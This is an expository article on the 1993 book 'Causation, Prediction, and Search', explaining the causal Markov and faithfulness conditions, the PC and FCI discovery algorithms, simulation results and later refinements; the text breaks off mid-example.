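# "Causation, Prediction, and Search" by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines: Its Theory, Algorithms and Reception

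## The road to 1993 and the book's two assumptions

*Causation, Prediction, and Search*, by the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines of Carnegie Mellon University, is a book about inferring causes from statistical data. It appeared in 1993, with a second edition in 2000. It deals mainly with data that don't come from experiments, such as survey answers or medical records. The authors work out when such data carry information about causes, give algorithms for extracting it, and show how to use the result to predict the effects of an intervention. Nearly all of this rests on the causal Markov condition and the faithfulness condition, two assumptions that link causes to probabilities.

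Statistics textbooks of the period taught that causes could not be inferred without experiments. Spirtes and colleagues take the usual argument from a 1978 textbook by Younger. If X and Y are correlated, X may cause Y, Y may cause X, each may cause the other, or a third variable may cause both. The sample may also be unrepresentative, or X and Y may be time series that merely drift together. Experiment is therefore "necessary to establish a cause". Spirtes and colleagues reply that this argument concerns only two measured variables, and that nobody had proved the alternatives remain indistinguishable when more are measured. The method of instrumental variables in econometrics was an encouraging precedent, because measuring a further variable can make it possible to estimate an effect that cannot be estimated from the first two alone. They dismiss the complaint about unrepresentative samples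 because a bad sample ruins any statistical estimate, causal or not. They think only the point about time series is sound.

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines present their project as a return to G. Udny Yule, a British statistician of the early twentieth century who wanted to know when one can reliably infer causal influence from samples. Ronald Fisher's view had since displaced Yule's. Fisher saw a deep divide between experimental and non-experimental inquiry, and held that without randomized trials statistics could do little to answer causal questions. The three philosophers found it odd that the statistical profession depended largely on uses of statistics it declared unwarranted, such as fitting regressions to predict what a policy would do.

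### Where the ideas came from

The oldest ingredient dates from 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that one unmeasured factor, general intelligence, lay behind people's scores on different mental tests. Suppose four scores have a single common cause and no other causal connection, and each is a linear function of that cause plus independent noise. Then, as Glymour (1999) explains in *Rabbit Hunting*, the correlations among them must satisfy the "tetrad equations":

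r12 × r34 = r13 × r24 = r14 × r23

Here r12 is the correlation between the first and second scores, and so on. Each correlation is the product of the strengths with which the common cause acts on the two scores, so all three products in the equations multiply the same four strengths. The equations therefore hold whatever the strengths are, and one can test a causal structure without knowing them. The 1993 book generalizes this method.

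Scheines traces the intermediate steps in *Computation and Causation*. The biologist Sewall Wright drew path diagrams, in which each arrow stands for a direct influence and carries a coefficient for its strength. In the 1950s and 1960s, Herbert Simon and the sociologist Hubert Blalock derived "prediction equations" from such diagrams. For example, in a linear chain X → Y → Z, the correlation of X with Z must equal the correlation of X with Y times that of Y with Z, whatever the coefficients are. Simon and Blalock worked case by case on small models and stated no general principle. The statisticians Kiiveri and Speed stated one in 1982, a version of what the book calls the Markov condition.

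Glymour and Scheines came to this subject through Spearman. In 1982, Scheines was a graduate student. He recalls working out tetrad equations by hand with Glymour and getting a different answer each time, until Glymour suggested writing a computer program. In 1987, Glymour, Scheines, Spirtes and Kevin Kelly published *Discovering Causal Structure*, which contained a general algorithm for computing the tetrad equations that a linear model implies and a heuristic search for improving a researcher's existing model. The book also showed how to compute which correlations vanish when one controls for another variable, but only for one control variable at a time, a result that Glymour says "seems pitiful in retrospect".

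The group lacked a rule covering any number of control variables and any kind of dependence, linear or not. They found it in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl's graphs gave machines a compact way to store and update uncertain information, and he was not mainly interested in discovering causes. Scheines reports that the group soon recognized its linear models as a special case of these graphs.

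### Causal graphs, colliders and d-separation

In a causal graph, an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y relative to the variables shown. For example, striking a match is a direct cause of the flame if the graph shows only those two variables, but an indirect cause if it also shows the heating of the sulphur. A variable's parents are its direct causes in the graph, and its descendants are the variables it affects, directly or through others. The graphs here have no cycles, so no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. A graph may omit any number of causes, but it must include every common cause of two variables it shows.

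*Causation, Prediction, and Search* does not define causation. In *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, Scheines explains the arrows in a causal graph through ideal interventions, which change one variable and affect the others only through it. For example, smoking causes both stained fingers and lung cancer. Removing the stains would not change the risk of cancer, because no arrow runs from stains to cancer. Scheines concedes that this explanation is circular, since intervening is itself a form of causing, but the aim was to connect causation with probability, not to reduce it to something else.

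The key probabilistic notion is conditional independence. X and Y are independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning X gives no further information about Y. In symbols, P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z). Spirtes and colleagues give the example of a child who is exposed to chicken pox at daycare, catches the virus and develops a rash. Exposure and rash are associated, but once the child is infected, the probability of a rash is the same whether the child caught the virus at daycare or at a Saturday playgroup.

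Conditioning on a middle variable thus removes a dependence in a chain, and conditioning on a common cause does the same for its effects. Dependence is instead created by conditioning on a collider, which is a variable on a path at which two arrowheads meet, like Y in X → Y ← Z. Pearl's example is a car that needs both a charged battery and fuel. Knowing the state of the battery does not help one predict whether the tank is empty. But if the car will not start, learning that the battery is charged makes an empty tank more likely.

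Two independent causes can become strongly dependent once their common effect is known. In an invented example, the battery is dead with probability 0.1, the tank is independently empty with probability 0.1, and nothing else can stop the car. The car then fails with probability 0.19, and given a failure, the probability that the tank is empty is 0.1/0.19, or about 53 percent. That probability rises to 100 percent if the battery turns out to work, and falls back to 10 percent if the battery turns out to be dead.

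This asymmetry makes it possible to infer direction. The chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z all make X and Z independent given Y, so independence data cannot distinguish them. The collider X → Y ← Z produces a different pattern, in which X and Z are independent but become dependent given Y.

Pearl's test of d-separation extends this reasoning to graphs of any size. To find out whether X and Y are independent given a set of variables, one examines every path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A path is open if every collider on it belongs to the set, or has a descendant in the set, and no other variable on it belongs to the set. If no path is open, the set d-separates X and Y. Take a graph from the book with two paths between X and Y:

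X → U ← Y

X ← W ← Z → V ← Y

If we condition on nothing, the colliders U and V block both paths, so X and Y are independent. Conditioning on U opens the short path, and conditioning on V opens the long one. Conditioning on both V and Z closes the long path again, because Z is not a collider. Pearl, Geiger and Verma proved that the test finds exactly the independences that follow from the Markov condition for the graph.

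### The causal Markov condition

The first assumption is that each variable is independent of its non-descendants, given its parents. In other words, once we know a variable's direct causes, the other variables in the system give no further information about it, unless they are its effects.

The condition is equivalent, for practical purposes, to a formula for the whole joint distribution:

P(V) = product of P(each variable | its parents)

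Suppose the car example has a fourth variable, whether the driver gets to work on time, which depends directly only on whether the car starts. The formula becomes P(battery, fuel, start, on time) = P(battery) × P(fuel) × P(start | battery, fuel) × P(on time | start). It implies that battery and fuel are independent, and that arriving on time is independent of both once one knows whether the car started. If each variable takes two values, an unrestricted distribution over the four needs 15 numbers, while this one needs 8. Each factor also corresponds to a separate mechanism in the system, one for each variable, which is why the same formula can later be used to predict the effects of interventions.

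Spirtes and colleagues prove that the Markov condition holds for one large class of systems, which includes the linear models of social science. In these systems, each variable is a fixed function of its parents and of unmeasured causes that affect it alone, and all the inputs from outside the system are independent of one another. For systems with irreducible chance, they have no such proof and simply assume the condition. They appeal to experience with electrical, mechanical and chemical devices, and to the practice of experiment itself, since a randomized trial would establish nothing if a dependence between treatment and outcome needed no causal explanation.

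The condition applies only to a set of variables that includes every common cause of its members. Causal sufficiency is the further assumption that the measured variables form such a set. Scheines says this assumption "rarely seems reasonable".

### The faithfulness condition

The Markov condition fixes which independences a graph must produce, and permits any number of others. On its own it supports few conclusions, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences and is therefore compatible with every distribution. The faithfulness condition closes the gap: the only conditional independences in the population are those that the Markov condition implies for the graph. (The book also states a weaker third condition, minimality, which follows from these two.)

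Scheines gives an example of how much faithfulness adds to the Markov condition. Suppose three variables are causally sufficient, X1 and X2 are independent, and no other marginal or conditional independence holds among the three. The Markov condition alone allows seven acyclic graphs: the collider X1 → X3 ← X2 and the six graphs that join every pair of variables. (Scheines counts nine, which is correct if the two cyclic triangles are included.) In those six graphs, X1 and X2 would be independent only through a coincidence in the strengths of the causal connections. Faithfulness rules them out and leaves the collider, so the observed independence determines the direction of both arrows.

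An earlier form of the idea appeared in the 1987 book as Spearman's principle, the rule that, other things being equal, one should prefer models that imply the observed constraints for all values of their coefficients. Glymour recalls a case that showed why the principle mattered. In Texas and Georgia, researchers gave randomly chosen groups of released prisoners monthly payments for six months. A year later the paid and unpaid groups had the same rearrest rates. The project leaders nevertheless concluded that payments reduce crime. They supposed that the money had also discouraged people from working, and that the resulting unemployment had increased crime by exactly enough to cancel the reduction. The sociologist Hans Zeisel resigned from the project's committee in protest. Glymour and his 1987 coauthors agreed with Zeisel that the result was evidence of no effect, but disputed his view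 that it allowed no other reading. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that only data on unemployment could decide the matter.

Exact cancellation is certainly possible. Spirtes and colleagues take an example from the statistician M. G. Kendall, with invented figures for 450 patients:

| | Treated: recovered | Untreated: recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 of 150 (67%) | 200 of 300 (67%) |
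| Men | 80 of 120 (67%) | 100 of 180 (56%) |
| Women | 20 of 30 (67%) | 100 of 120 (83%) |

Treatment is associated with more recovery among men and less among women, and the two associations cancel in the whole population. The natural causal graph has arrows from sex to treatment, from sex to recovery and from treatment to recovery. This graph implies no independences, but treatment and recovery are independent in the population, so the population is unfaithful to the graph.

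In 1951 E. H. Simpson gave a more puzzling variant, in which the treated survive more often than the untreated among both men (8 of 13 against 4 of 7) and women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5), yet overall exactly half of each group survives. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines point out that only one graph is faithful to these figures, and it makes sex a common effect of treatment and survival. Background knowledge about sex rules that graph out, but with three unlabelled variables an investigator who assumed faithfulness would infer the wrong graph.

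Theorem 3.2 of the book addresses how often such exact cancellation should be expected in linear models. In an example of Scheines's, a higher tax rate raises revenue directly, with strength a. It also depresses economic activity, with strength b, and activity raises revenue, with strength c. The overall association between tax rate and revenue vanishes only if a + bc = 0. The triples (a, b, c) that satisfy this equation form a surface in three-dimensional space, and a surface has no volume. The theorem extends this result to every acyclic linear model. A vanishing partial correlation (the linear counterpart of a conditional independence) that the graph does not imply occurs only for a set of coefficients and variances with measure zero. Exact cancellation therefore has probability zero under any distribution over the parameters that is spread smoothly, with no probability concentrated on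 such a set.

This result is weaker than it may sound. A set of measure zero is not impossible to hit, just as a surface has no volume but still contains infinitely many points. The smooth spread is also an assumption about how nature or society sets the parameters, and one can doubt it wherever something adjusts one influence to offset another. The theorem covers only linear models; the authors expected a similar result for discrete variables like Kendall's but had not tried to prove it. They also note that faithfulness can fail when some variables completely determine others. Finally, the theorem covers only exact cancellation. Near-cancellation, which a finite sample may not distinguish from exact cancellation, occupies a set with nonzero volume. Scheines defends faithfulness as a codified preference for explaining regularities by structure instead of luck, and adds that it is "by no means"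 a guarantee.

### Objections to the Markov condition

Philosophers had attacked the other assumption before the book appeared. Wesley Salmon held that some common causes do not make their effects independent. In a version of his example, a cue ball strikes balls 1 and 2, each of which may drop into a pocket. Given that a collision took place, learning that ball 1 went in still raises the probability that ball 2 did, although neither ball acts on the other. Spirtes and colleagues reply that "a collision took place" describes the cause too crudely, and that given the cue ball's exact momentum, what happens to ball 1 provides no further information about ball 2. The reply seems right for billiards, but the variables practitioners use are often as crude as Salmon's. A coarse measurement of a common cause leaves a dependence between its effects that is easy to mistake for a causal link.

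Elliott Sober objected that many correlations have no common cause that accounts for them. Bread prices in England and the sea level in Venice have both risen over the centuries, so they correlate. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines answer with a point of Yule's about mixed populations. Suppose half of all fathers and sons have a trait, a tenth of mothers and daughters have it, and nobody inherits it. If the father-son and mother-daughter records are pooled in equal parts, 43 percent of the children of parents with the trait have it, compared with 30 percent of all children. The apparent inheritance comes from sex, a common cause missing from the pooled record. In the same way, a record of bread prices and sea levels mixes populations from different dates.

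This answer is less satisfying than the one to Salmon. Sex is at least a plausible cause of a trait, but a date is an odd cause, and nobody can intervene on it. The authors concede that the variable that divides a mixed population into subgroups may be of no scientific interest. For example, two skills might correlate among patients with the same language disorder only because the group combines different kinds of brain damage, not because the skills share a mental capacity. The Markov condition holds in such cases only if we accept common causes that explain very little.

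Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat quantum mechanics as the most fundamental objection to the Markov condition. Some processes produce pairs of particles that fly apart, and measurements on the two correlate however distant they are. In 1964 the physicist John Bell derived a limit on such correlations by assuming that some state of the pair at its origin makes the two results independent. Correlations measured in experiments exceed this limit. Spirtes and colleagues accept that the Markov condition appears to be false here, unless causes can act instantaneously at a distance. They still use it elsewhere, just as astronomers still compute orbits with classical mechanics. They also argue that it makes little sense to adopt the obvious weaker principle, which requires only that a variable's parents screen it off from its more remote causes. Under that principle, a variable with even the slightest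 influence on Y would have to be independent of Y given Y's parents, but a variable with no influence on Y would not.

Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, found that the trouble extends to the second assumption. In a Bell experiment, two distant experimenters each choose a setting and record an outcome. The two settings are independent of each other, and each outcome is independent of the distant setting given the local one, since otherwise the experimenters could signal faster than light. Except in special cases, these are the only independences, and they hold whether or not the correlations exceed Bell's limit. An algorithm that uses only independences therefore cannot detect when the limit is exceeded. It may favour an ordinary shared cause even when Bell's theorem shows that such a cause could not have produced the data.

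Other causal graphs can reproduce the correlations if they let influences travel faster than light, let a hidden variable affect the experimenters' choices, or let causes act backwards in time. Wood and Spekkens show that all of these graphs violate faithfulness. In each one, a path connects one experimenter's setting to the other's outcome, so the two should correlate, and they are independent only if the parameters take special values. Keeping the Markov condition for quantum experiments therefore requires giving up faithfulness.

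Some physicists accept that consequence. In Antony Valentini's version of the de Broglie–Bohm theory, a wave that acts faster than light guides particles, and the signals cancel because matter has settled into an equilibrium, much as a gas does. The measure-zero argument assumes that nothing drives the parameters towards the cancelling values, so it does not apply to such a process.

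## The PC algorithm: finding causal structure when all common causes are measured

Under the Markov and faithfulness conditions, the independences in a population determine part of its causal graph, which the PC algorithm is designed to recover. The algorithm starts by connecting every pair of variables. It then removes the connection between any two that the data indicate are independent given some set of the others, and directs as many of the remaining connections as it can. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2007), in *Estimating High-Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs with the PC-Algorithm*, trace the name to the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour.

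Spirtes and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under four assumptions:

- The measured variables are causally sufficient, so no common cause of two of them is missing.
- Every unit in the population (every person, say) has the same causal relations among the variables.
- The population distribution is faithful to an acyclic causal graph. For linear models, it is enough that the vanishing partial correlations match the graph.
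- Every statistical decision that the algorithm relies on is correct for the population.

They admit that real data often fail to meet these assumptions, but argue that most causal models published in medicine and social science need assumptions just as strong. The fourth assumption, that the test decisions are correct, is stronger than the algorithm strictly needs. For example, if several sets of variables make A and B independent, a wrong test result on one set does no harm as long as a later test on another set is right. Still, Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, call this arguably the most fragile assumption in practice, since no test on a finite sample always agrees with the population.

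### From SGS to PC

Under faithfulness, an edge joins two variables exactly when conditioning on any set of other variables leaves them dependent. The SGS algorithm, which Glymour and Spirtes proposed in 1989, applies this rule directly. For each pair, it searches the subsets of the other variables and deletes the edge if conditioning on one of them makes the pair independent. If the edge is real, no such subset exists, so the algorithm has to try them all. With 37 variables, that means 2^35 tests, about 34 billion, for every true edge.

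Many of these tests would also be useless. If each of the 37 variables takes three values, a test that conditions on the other 35 divides the sample among 3^35 combinations of values, about 5 × 10^16. Even with a very large sample, nearly all of these combinations would be empty.

PC avoids most of this work by using a fact about acyclic graphs. If no edge joins X and Y, then either the parents of X or the parents of Y d-separate them. A variable's parents are always among its neighbours (the variables that share an edge with it), so it is enough to condition on sets of current neighbours, and there are fewer of these as the search deletes edges. The algorithm runs as follows:

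1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Test each pair for independence without conditioning on anything, and delete the edge if the pair is independent.
3. Test each pair that still has an edge, conditioning on one neighbour of either variable, then on two neighbours of the same variable, then on three, and so on. Whenever a set makes the pair independent, delete the edge and record the set. Stop when no variable has enough neighbours left to form a larger set.
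4. Find every triple X – Y – Z in which no edge joins X and Z. Orient it as X → Y ← Z if the set recorded for X and Z does not contain Y.
5. Direct any further edge whose opposite direction would create a new collider of this kind or a cycle.

Step 4 works because a set that separates X from Z excludes Y if Y is a collider and includes Y otherwise.

The book's version of step 5 can leave an edge undirected even though only one direction is possible. Kalisch and Bühlmann note that Meek published a complete set of rules in 1995.

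### A worked example

Spirtes and colleagues illustrate the search with five variables whose true graph has the arrows A → B, B → C, B → D, C → E and D → E. The algorithm starts with all ten possible edges.

| Variables conditioned on | Independences found | Edges left |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 |
| One | A and C, A and D, A and E, C and D, all given B | 6 |
| Two | B and E, given C and D | 5 |

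The five remaining edges are A – B, B – C, B – D, C – E and D – E. No edge joins C and D, and the set that separated them, {B}, does not contain E, so the algorithm orients C → E ← D. In each of the other five triples, such as A – B – C, the middle variable belongs to the set that separated the outer two, so it is not a collider. No further rule applies, and A – B, B – C and B – D stay undirected.

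The output is a pattern, a partly directed graph that stands for every causal graph implying the same independences. Here the undirected edges can take any directions that do not make two arrowheads meet at B. Four graphs qualify, and all of them contain C → E ← D:

- A → B, B → C, B → D (the true graph)
- B → A, B → C, B → D
- C → B, B → A, B → D
- D → B, B → A, B → C

Verma and Pearl proved that two acyclic graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders between variables that no edge joins. The four graphs meet both conditions, so we cannot distinguish them using data on independence among these five variables, however much we collect. But changing A would affect every other variable in the true graph and none in the other three.

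Measuring another variable can show which of two equivalent graphs is correct. Suppose F affects A and is connected with B only through A. Data on independence can then distinguish the chain F → A → B from the collider F → A ← B. Spirtes and colleagues prove that extra variables could in principle distinguish any two equivalent graphs, if suitable ones exist and can be measured. Knowing which variables come earlier in time can also settle the direction of edges.

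### How many tests the search needs

Let n be the number of variables and k the largest number of edges at any one variable in the true graph. In the worst case, the number of tests is at most

2 · (n choose 2) · Σ(i=0..k) (n−1 choose i)

The factor before the sum is the number of ordered pairs of variables, and the sum is the number of conditioning sets of up to k variables. In the example, n is 5 and k is 3, because B has three edges, so the bound is 20 × (1 + 4 + 6 + 4) = 300. The bound is loose, since the search in the example never needs more than 54 different tests.

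For 37 variables with at most three edges each, the formula gives about 10 million tests for the whole graph, while SGS needs 34 billion for a single edge. The number of tests PC needs grows exponentially with k, so it suits sparse graphs, in which each variable has few direct causes and effects. Spirtes and colleagues reported that PC could recover such graphs with as many as a hundred variables.

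### Wrong tests and how they spread

With real data, the algorithm has to decide from a sample whether two variables are independent. For linear models with normally distributed variables, the book uses Fisher's z. If r is the sample partial correlation of X and Y given a set C, |C| is the number of variables in C and N is the sample size, then

z = ½ × √(N − |C| − 3) × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

At the usual 5 percent significance level, PC treats X and Y as independent if z lies between −1.96 and 1.96. If their partial correlation r, given one other variable, is 0.15 in a sample of 100, z is 1.48 and PC deletes the edge between them. With the same r in a sample of 1,000, z is 4.77 and the edge stays. PC therefore treats variables as independent when it fails to detect a dependence, so it tends to miss weak causal links in small samples.

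For discrete variables, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines compare the observed number of cases in each combination of values with the number expected under independence, using the statistic G² = 2 × Σ observed × ln(observed/expected). If the sample is less than ten times the number of combinations, they reverse the default by assuming that the variables are dependent and keeping the edge.

The search runs many tests, and the result of one affects which others it runs, so the 5 percent level does not mean that 5 percent of the edges will be wrong. Colombo and Maathuis (2012) give a five-variable example in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*. The true graph has every edge except X1 – X2 and X2 – X4, and X2 and X4 are independent given X1 and X3. Suppose the only test error is a result that X3 and X4 are independent given X1 and X5.

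If PC tests X3 and X4 first, it deletes the edge between them, and X3 is no longer a neighbour of X4. The algorithm conditions only on neighbours, so it never tries the set {X1, X3} when it tests X2 and X4. It therefore keeps a false edge between X2 and X4 as well as losing the true one between X3 and X4. If it had tested X2 and X4 first, it would have made only one mistake. The same data can thus produce different graphs depending on the order in which the variables are listed.

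Mistakes about direction spread further. If a test error puts the wrong variable in a recorded set, step 4 can create a false collider, and step 5 then uses its arrowheads to direct other edges. Spirtes and colleagues also describe a graph in which only one edge connects two large groups of variables. If a test error deletes that edge, the output implies that the two groups are independent, even when the sample contains strong correlations between them.

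SGS is safer than PC in one respect. Its conditioning sets do not depend on which edges remain, so a wrong decision about one pair of variables cannot add or remove an edge elsewhere. But SGS runs more tests on each true edge, and any one of those tests can wrongly delete the edge.

### Trials on simulated data

Spirtes and colleagues could not derive error rates mathematically, so they estimated them by simulation. In their most prominent trial, they used the graph of ALARM, a network with 37 variables and 46 edges that physicians had built to model emergency medicine. They gave each arrow a random linear strength between 0.1 and 0.9 and generated three samples of 2,000 cases. PC had no prior information about the directions of the edges. It recovered all but two of the edges from each sample and added a false edge in one case. Each run took less than fifteen seconds on a workstation of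 the time.

Larger trials also measured errors in the directions of edges. For each kind of error, the table gives the percentage of possible errors that occurred, judged against the pattern that perfect data would produce.

| Data (10,000 cases per sample) | False edges | Missed edges | False arrowheads | Missed arrowheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of ten samples | 0.06% | 4.1% | 17% | 3.5% |
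| Discrete, first sample | 0% | 4.3% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| Discrete, second sample | 0.2% | 4.3% | 5.0% | 10.4% |

In each row PC missed about two of the 46 edges and added almost none. Its arrowheads were much less reliable, and results for the two discrete samples differed widely even though both came from the same network. The conditions were favourable, since the simulated data satisfied every assumption except the one about correct decisions.

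ALARM is a sparse network, and denser graphs are harder to recover. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines also generated random graphs with 10 or 50 variables and an average of between two and five edges per variable. With five edges per variable, the standard version of PC missed over 30 percent of the true edges even in samples of 5,000. With ten variables, about two edges per variable and at least 1,000 cases, PC had a false-arrowhead rate of about 20 percent, compared with about 6 percent for SGS, but it missed about 8 percent of the true arrowheads, compared with about 20 percent for SGS.

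### Published studies reanalysed

The book's main example with real data is a 1989 study by Rodgers and Maranto of why some academic psychologists publish more than others. The sample contained 162 psychologists, and the variables were ability, sex, the quality of the graduate programme, publications during graduate school, the quality of the first job, later publications and citations. Rodgers and Maranto drew six causal models from earlier work, mostly theories in economics, sociology and psychology, and none fitted the data. They then combined the arrows of all six, added two more and removed those that were not statistically significant. The result had eleven arrows and fitted well. They maintained that only theory could have led them to it, because several models can fit any data.

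Spirtes and colleagues gave PC the published correlations and the common-sense time order of the variables. For instance, the quality of a first job cannot affect the quality of an earlier graduate programme. At a significance level of 10 percent, PC found ten of the eleven arrows within seconds, missing one of the three weakest. At 5 percent, it also missed the arrow from publications in graduate school to later publications. Spirtes and colleagues concluded that social theory had contributed almost nothing beyond common sense.

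That conclusion is a fair criticism of Rodgers and Maranto's argument, but the result is weaker evidence that PC finds true causes. The program recovered the edges but relied on the time order it was given for their directions. Nobody knows the true graph. Rodgers and Maranto had already adjusted their model to the same correlations, so the two models agree partly because both were fitted to the same data.

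Other reanalyses were less successful. Blau and Duncan's 1967 study of 20,700 Americans related a person's occupation to their education, their first job, and their father's education and occupation. PC returned a graph with every possible edge but one, which gives almost no information about causal structure. The graph included an arrow from the father's education to the first job that Blau and Duncan had left out. Spirtes and colleagues took the near-complete graph as a sign that the strengths of these influences vary between families. Mixing such families can create dependences, as in Yule's example of inheritance, and this leaves the algorithm few edges to delete.

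### Scaling up and removing order-dependence

Later researchers applied PC to far more variables than the book had considered, often with fewer cases than variables. Kalisch and Bühlmann proved that the number of variables can grow as any fixed power of the sample size while the chance of any error in the pattern still tends to zero. The convergence is uniform, meaning that one sample size keeps the chance of error low whatever the true distribution. Faithfulness alone guarantees only pointwise consistency, in which the required sample size depends on the unknown true distribution.

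The stronger guarantee also requires normally distributed data and a sparse graph. Every nonzero partial correlation must exceed a minimum size, which may shrink as the sample grows, but not too fast. This condition excludes the near-cancellations that faithfulness permits. An investigator cannot confirm it from the data, and the significance level used in the proof depends on the unknown minimum.

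Kalisch and Bühlmann also ran simulations. With 2,187 variables, 300 cases and an average of 3.5 neighbours per variable, PC found 80.5 percent of the true edges and wrongly reported 0.12 percent of the absent ones. Because a graph of this size has nearly 2.4 million absent edges, these rates imply roughly 3,100 true edges in the output and 2,900 false ones. They used a 5 percent significance level here, although levels between 0.5 and 1 percent worked best in their tests on smaller graphs. Speed was no longer a problem, as a graph with 1,000 variables and an average of eight neighbours took about 25 minutes on a desktop processor.

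The order of the variables also mattered much more in large graphs. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast samples, using 25 random orderings. Each run produced about 5,000 edges, and about 2,000 of these appeared in no more than half of the orderings. They then used the graphs to rank the effects of genes on one another, and checked the rankings against experiments that had disabled individual genes. Some orderings did much better than an earlier published ranking that had clearly beaten chance, while others were indistinguishable from random guessing.

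Their remedy, PC-stable, fixes each variable's list of neighbours before it starts on conditioning sets of a given size, and updates the lists only when it moves to the next size. In the five-variable example, X3 then stays on the list for X4 long enough for the algorithm to try conditioning on {X1, X3}, and the false edge disappears whatever the order. The true edge between X3 and X4 is still missing, because PC-stable cannot correct a wrong test result. PC-stable also runs more tests and takes longer, as *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) points out, although a computer can run the tests for each size in parallel.

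PC-stable makes the edges independent of the order of the variables, but not their directions. To address the directions, Colombo and Maathuis combined it with a cautious rule from 2006, which checks every set of neighbours that separates X from Z. Y is classed as a collider if none of these sets contain it, as a non-collider if all of them do, and is otherwise left undecided. They found that on real samples the rule often settled very few triples, so they proposed a majority vote among the sets as an alternative. In their simulations, the modified algorithms performed about as well as the originals on small problems and better on large ones.

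### Newer independence tests

None of these changes helps if the tests are unsuitable. Fisher's z detects only linear dependence, so it can miss a strong curved relationship. PC works with any test, and Averin and colleagues sort the available ones into six families, based on partial correlations, contingency tables, regression, nearest neighbours, kernels (functions that measure how similar two cases are) and machine learning. The more flexible tests can detect nonlinear dependence, but many are slow, and all lose power as the conditioning set grows.

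Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable Conditional Resampling via Flow Matching for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, try to reduce the computation that one flexible approach requires. To test whether X and Y are independent given a set S, the method generates artificial copies of X from S, without using Y. It then checks whether the real X is more strongly associated with Y than the copies are. If 2 of 99 copies show an association at least as strong, the p-value is (1 + 2)/(1 + 99), or 0.03. Earlier versions needed a new machine-learning model for each combination of X and S, and a PC search can involve thousands of combinations. Zhao and colleagues train a single neural network on all the variables and use it to generate copies of whichever variable a test requires. A faster test first removes many of the edges, so the slower resampling test has fewer to check.

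On simulated nonlinear data, this method recovered patterns better than versions of PC-stable did. Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the test reports a dependence that does not exist, but the limit holds only with far more training data than test data. If the network's squared error is inversely proportional to the size of the training set, that set must grow faster than the fifth power of the test sample's size. The proof does not cover how often the test misses a real dependence, the mistake that makes PC delete true edges. On gene-expression data from human embryonic stem cells, the method returned smaller graphs than PC with Fisher's z, though smaller graphs are not necessarily more accurate.

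## The FCI algorithm and the prediction of interventions

PC's output can be wrong even when every independence test is right, because the algorithm assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that no unmeasured variable affects two or more of the measured ones. Spirtes and colleagues warned against taking this assumption for granted, since researchers often fail to measure such variables. Until methods exist to detect these variables, they wrote, most causal inference from observational data is "guesswork at best and pseudo-science at worst". Chapter 6 offers such a method, the Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm.

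### How a hidden common cause misleads PC

A familiar mistake is to take X for a cause of Y when an unmeasured variable causes both. An unmeasured common cause of two variables can also create a false arrow from a third variable to one of them, as in the book's chemistry example. Reagents A and B form an intermediate C, which turns into a product D, and an unmeasured variable affects both C and D. A chemist suspects that A and B can also form D without C. Unable to fix the concentration of C, the chemist compares runs in which it happens to be the same, finds that A and D still correlate, and announces a second mechanism. The correlation disappears when another chemist blocks C with a masking agent.

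An unmeasured impurity F had affected both C and D, so the true graph contained A → C → D and C ← F → D. Conditioning on C blocks the path A → C → D, but it also opens the path A → C ← F → D, because C is a collider there. No set of measured variables therefore separates A from D, and PC keeps an edge between them, even though A affects D only through C and no unmeasured variable causes both A and D.

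Hidden causes also defeat PC's shortcut of conditioning only on neighbours. In a graph based on one in the book, T1 and T2 are unmeasured:

A ← T1 → B ← F ← C → H → D ← T2 → E

The graph also has the arrows B → E and D → A. To block the two short paths between A and E, one must condition on B and D. But both are colliders on the long path, so conditioning on them opens it, and only adding F, C or H to the conditioning set closes it again. PC never conditions on these three variables because none is a neighbour of A or E, so it leaves a false edge between A and E.

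### How FCI works

FCI reuses PC's search and then widens it:

1. Delete edges as PC does, and orient the colliders provisionally.
2. For each pair that still has an edge, list the further variables that might help to separate it. A variable V is on A's list if a path runs from A to V on which every variable in between is a collider, or might be one because it forms a triangle with its neighbours on the path. Delete the edge if any subset of either variable's list makes the pair independent.
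3. Erase all directions, put a circle at both ends of every remaining edge, and orient the edges again.

In the example, the list for A is B, D and F. These three separate A from E, so FCI deletes the false edge. The wider search takes a lot of computation, which Averin and colleagues note grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. A 2012 variant called RFCI conditions only on neighbours, which makes it much faster but can make its output less informative.

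The 1993 version orients edges with five rules, the first three of which it adapts from PC:

- If no edge joins A and C, and the set that separated them excludes their shared neighbour B, both edges get an arrowhead at B.
- If that set includes B, and the edge from A already has an arrowhead at B, the other edge becomes B → C.
- If a chain of arrows leads from A to B and an edge also joins them, that edge gets an arrowhead at B.
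- If B is a collider between A and C, and A and C are independent given B's neighbour D, the edge between B and D gets an arrowhead at B. If B caused D, conditioning on D would have made A and C dependent.
- Certain longer paths, which the book calls definite discriminating paths, settle whether a variable inside a triangle is a collider.

The marks have these meanings, provided that the variables do not influence which cases enter the sample:

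| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, perhaps through other variables |
| A ↔ B | An unmeasured variable causes both, and neither causes the other |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A; A may cause B, a hidden variable may cause both, or both may be true |
| A o–o B | The independences do not settle either end |

### Proving a cause without causal sufficiency

One of the book's graphs shows how FCI can establish causation. The measured variables are income, parents' smoking habits, smoking and lung cancer. In the true graph, income and parents' habits each cause smoking, and smoking causes cancer. The investigator does not know whether any relevant variables are unmeasured.

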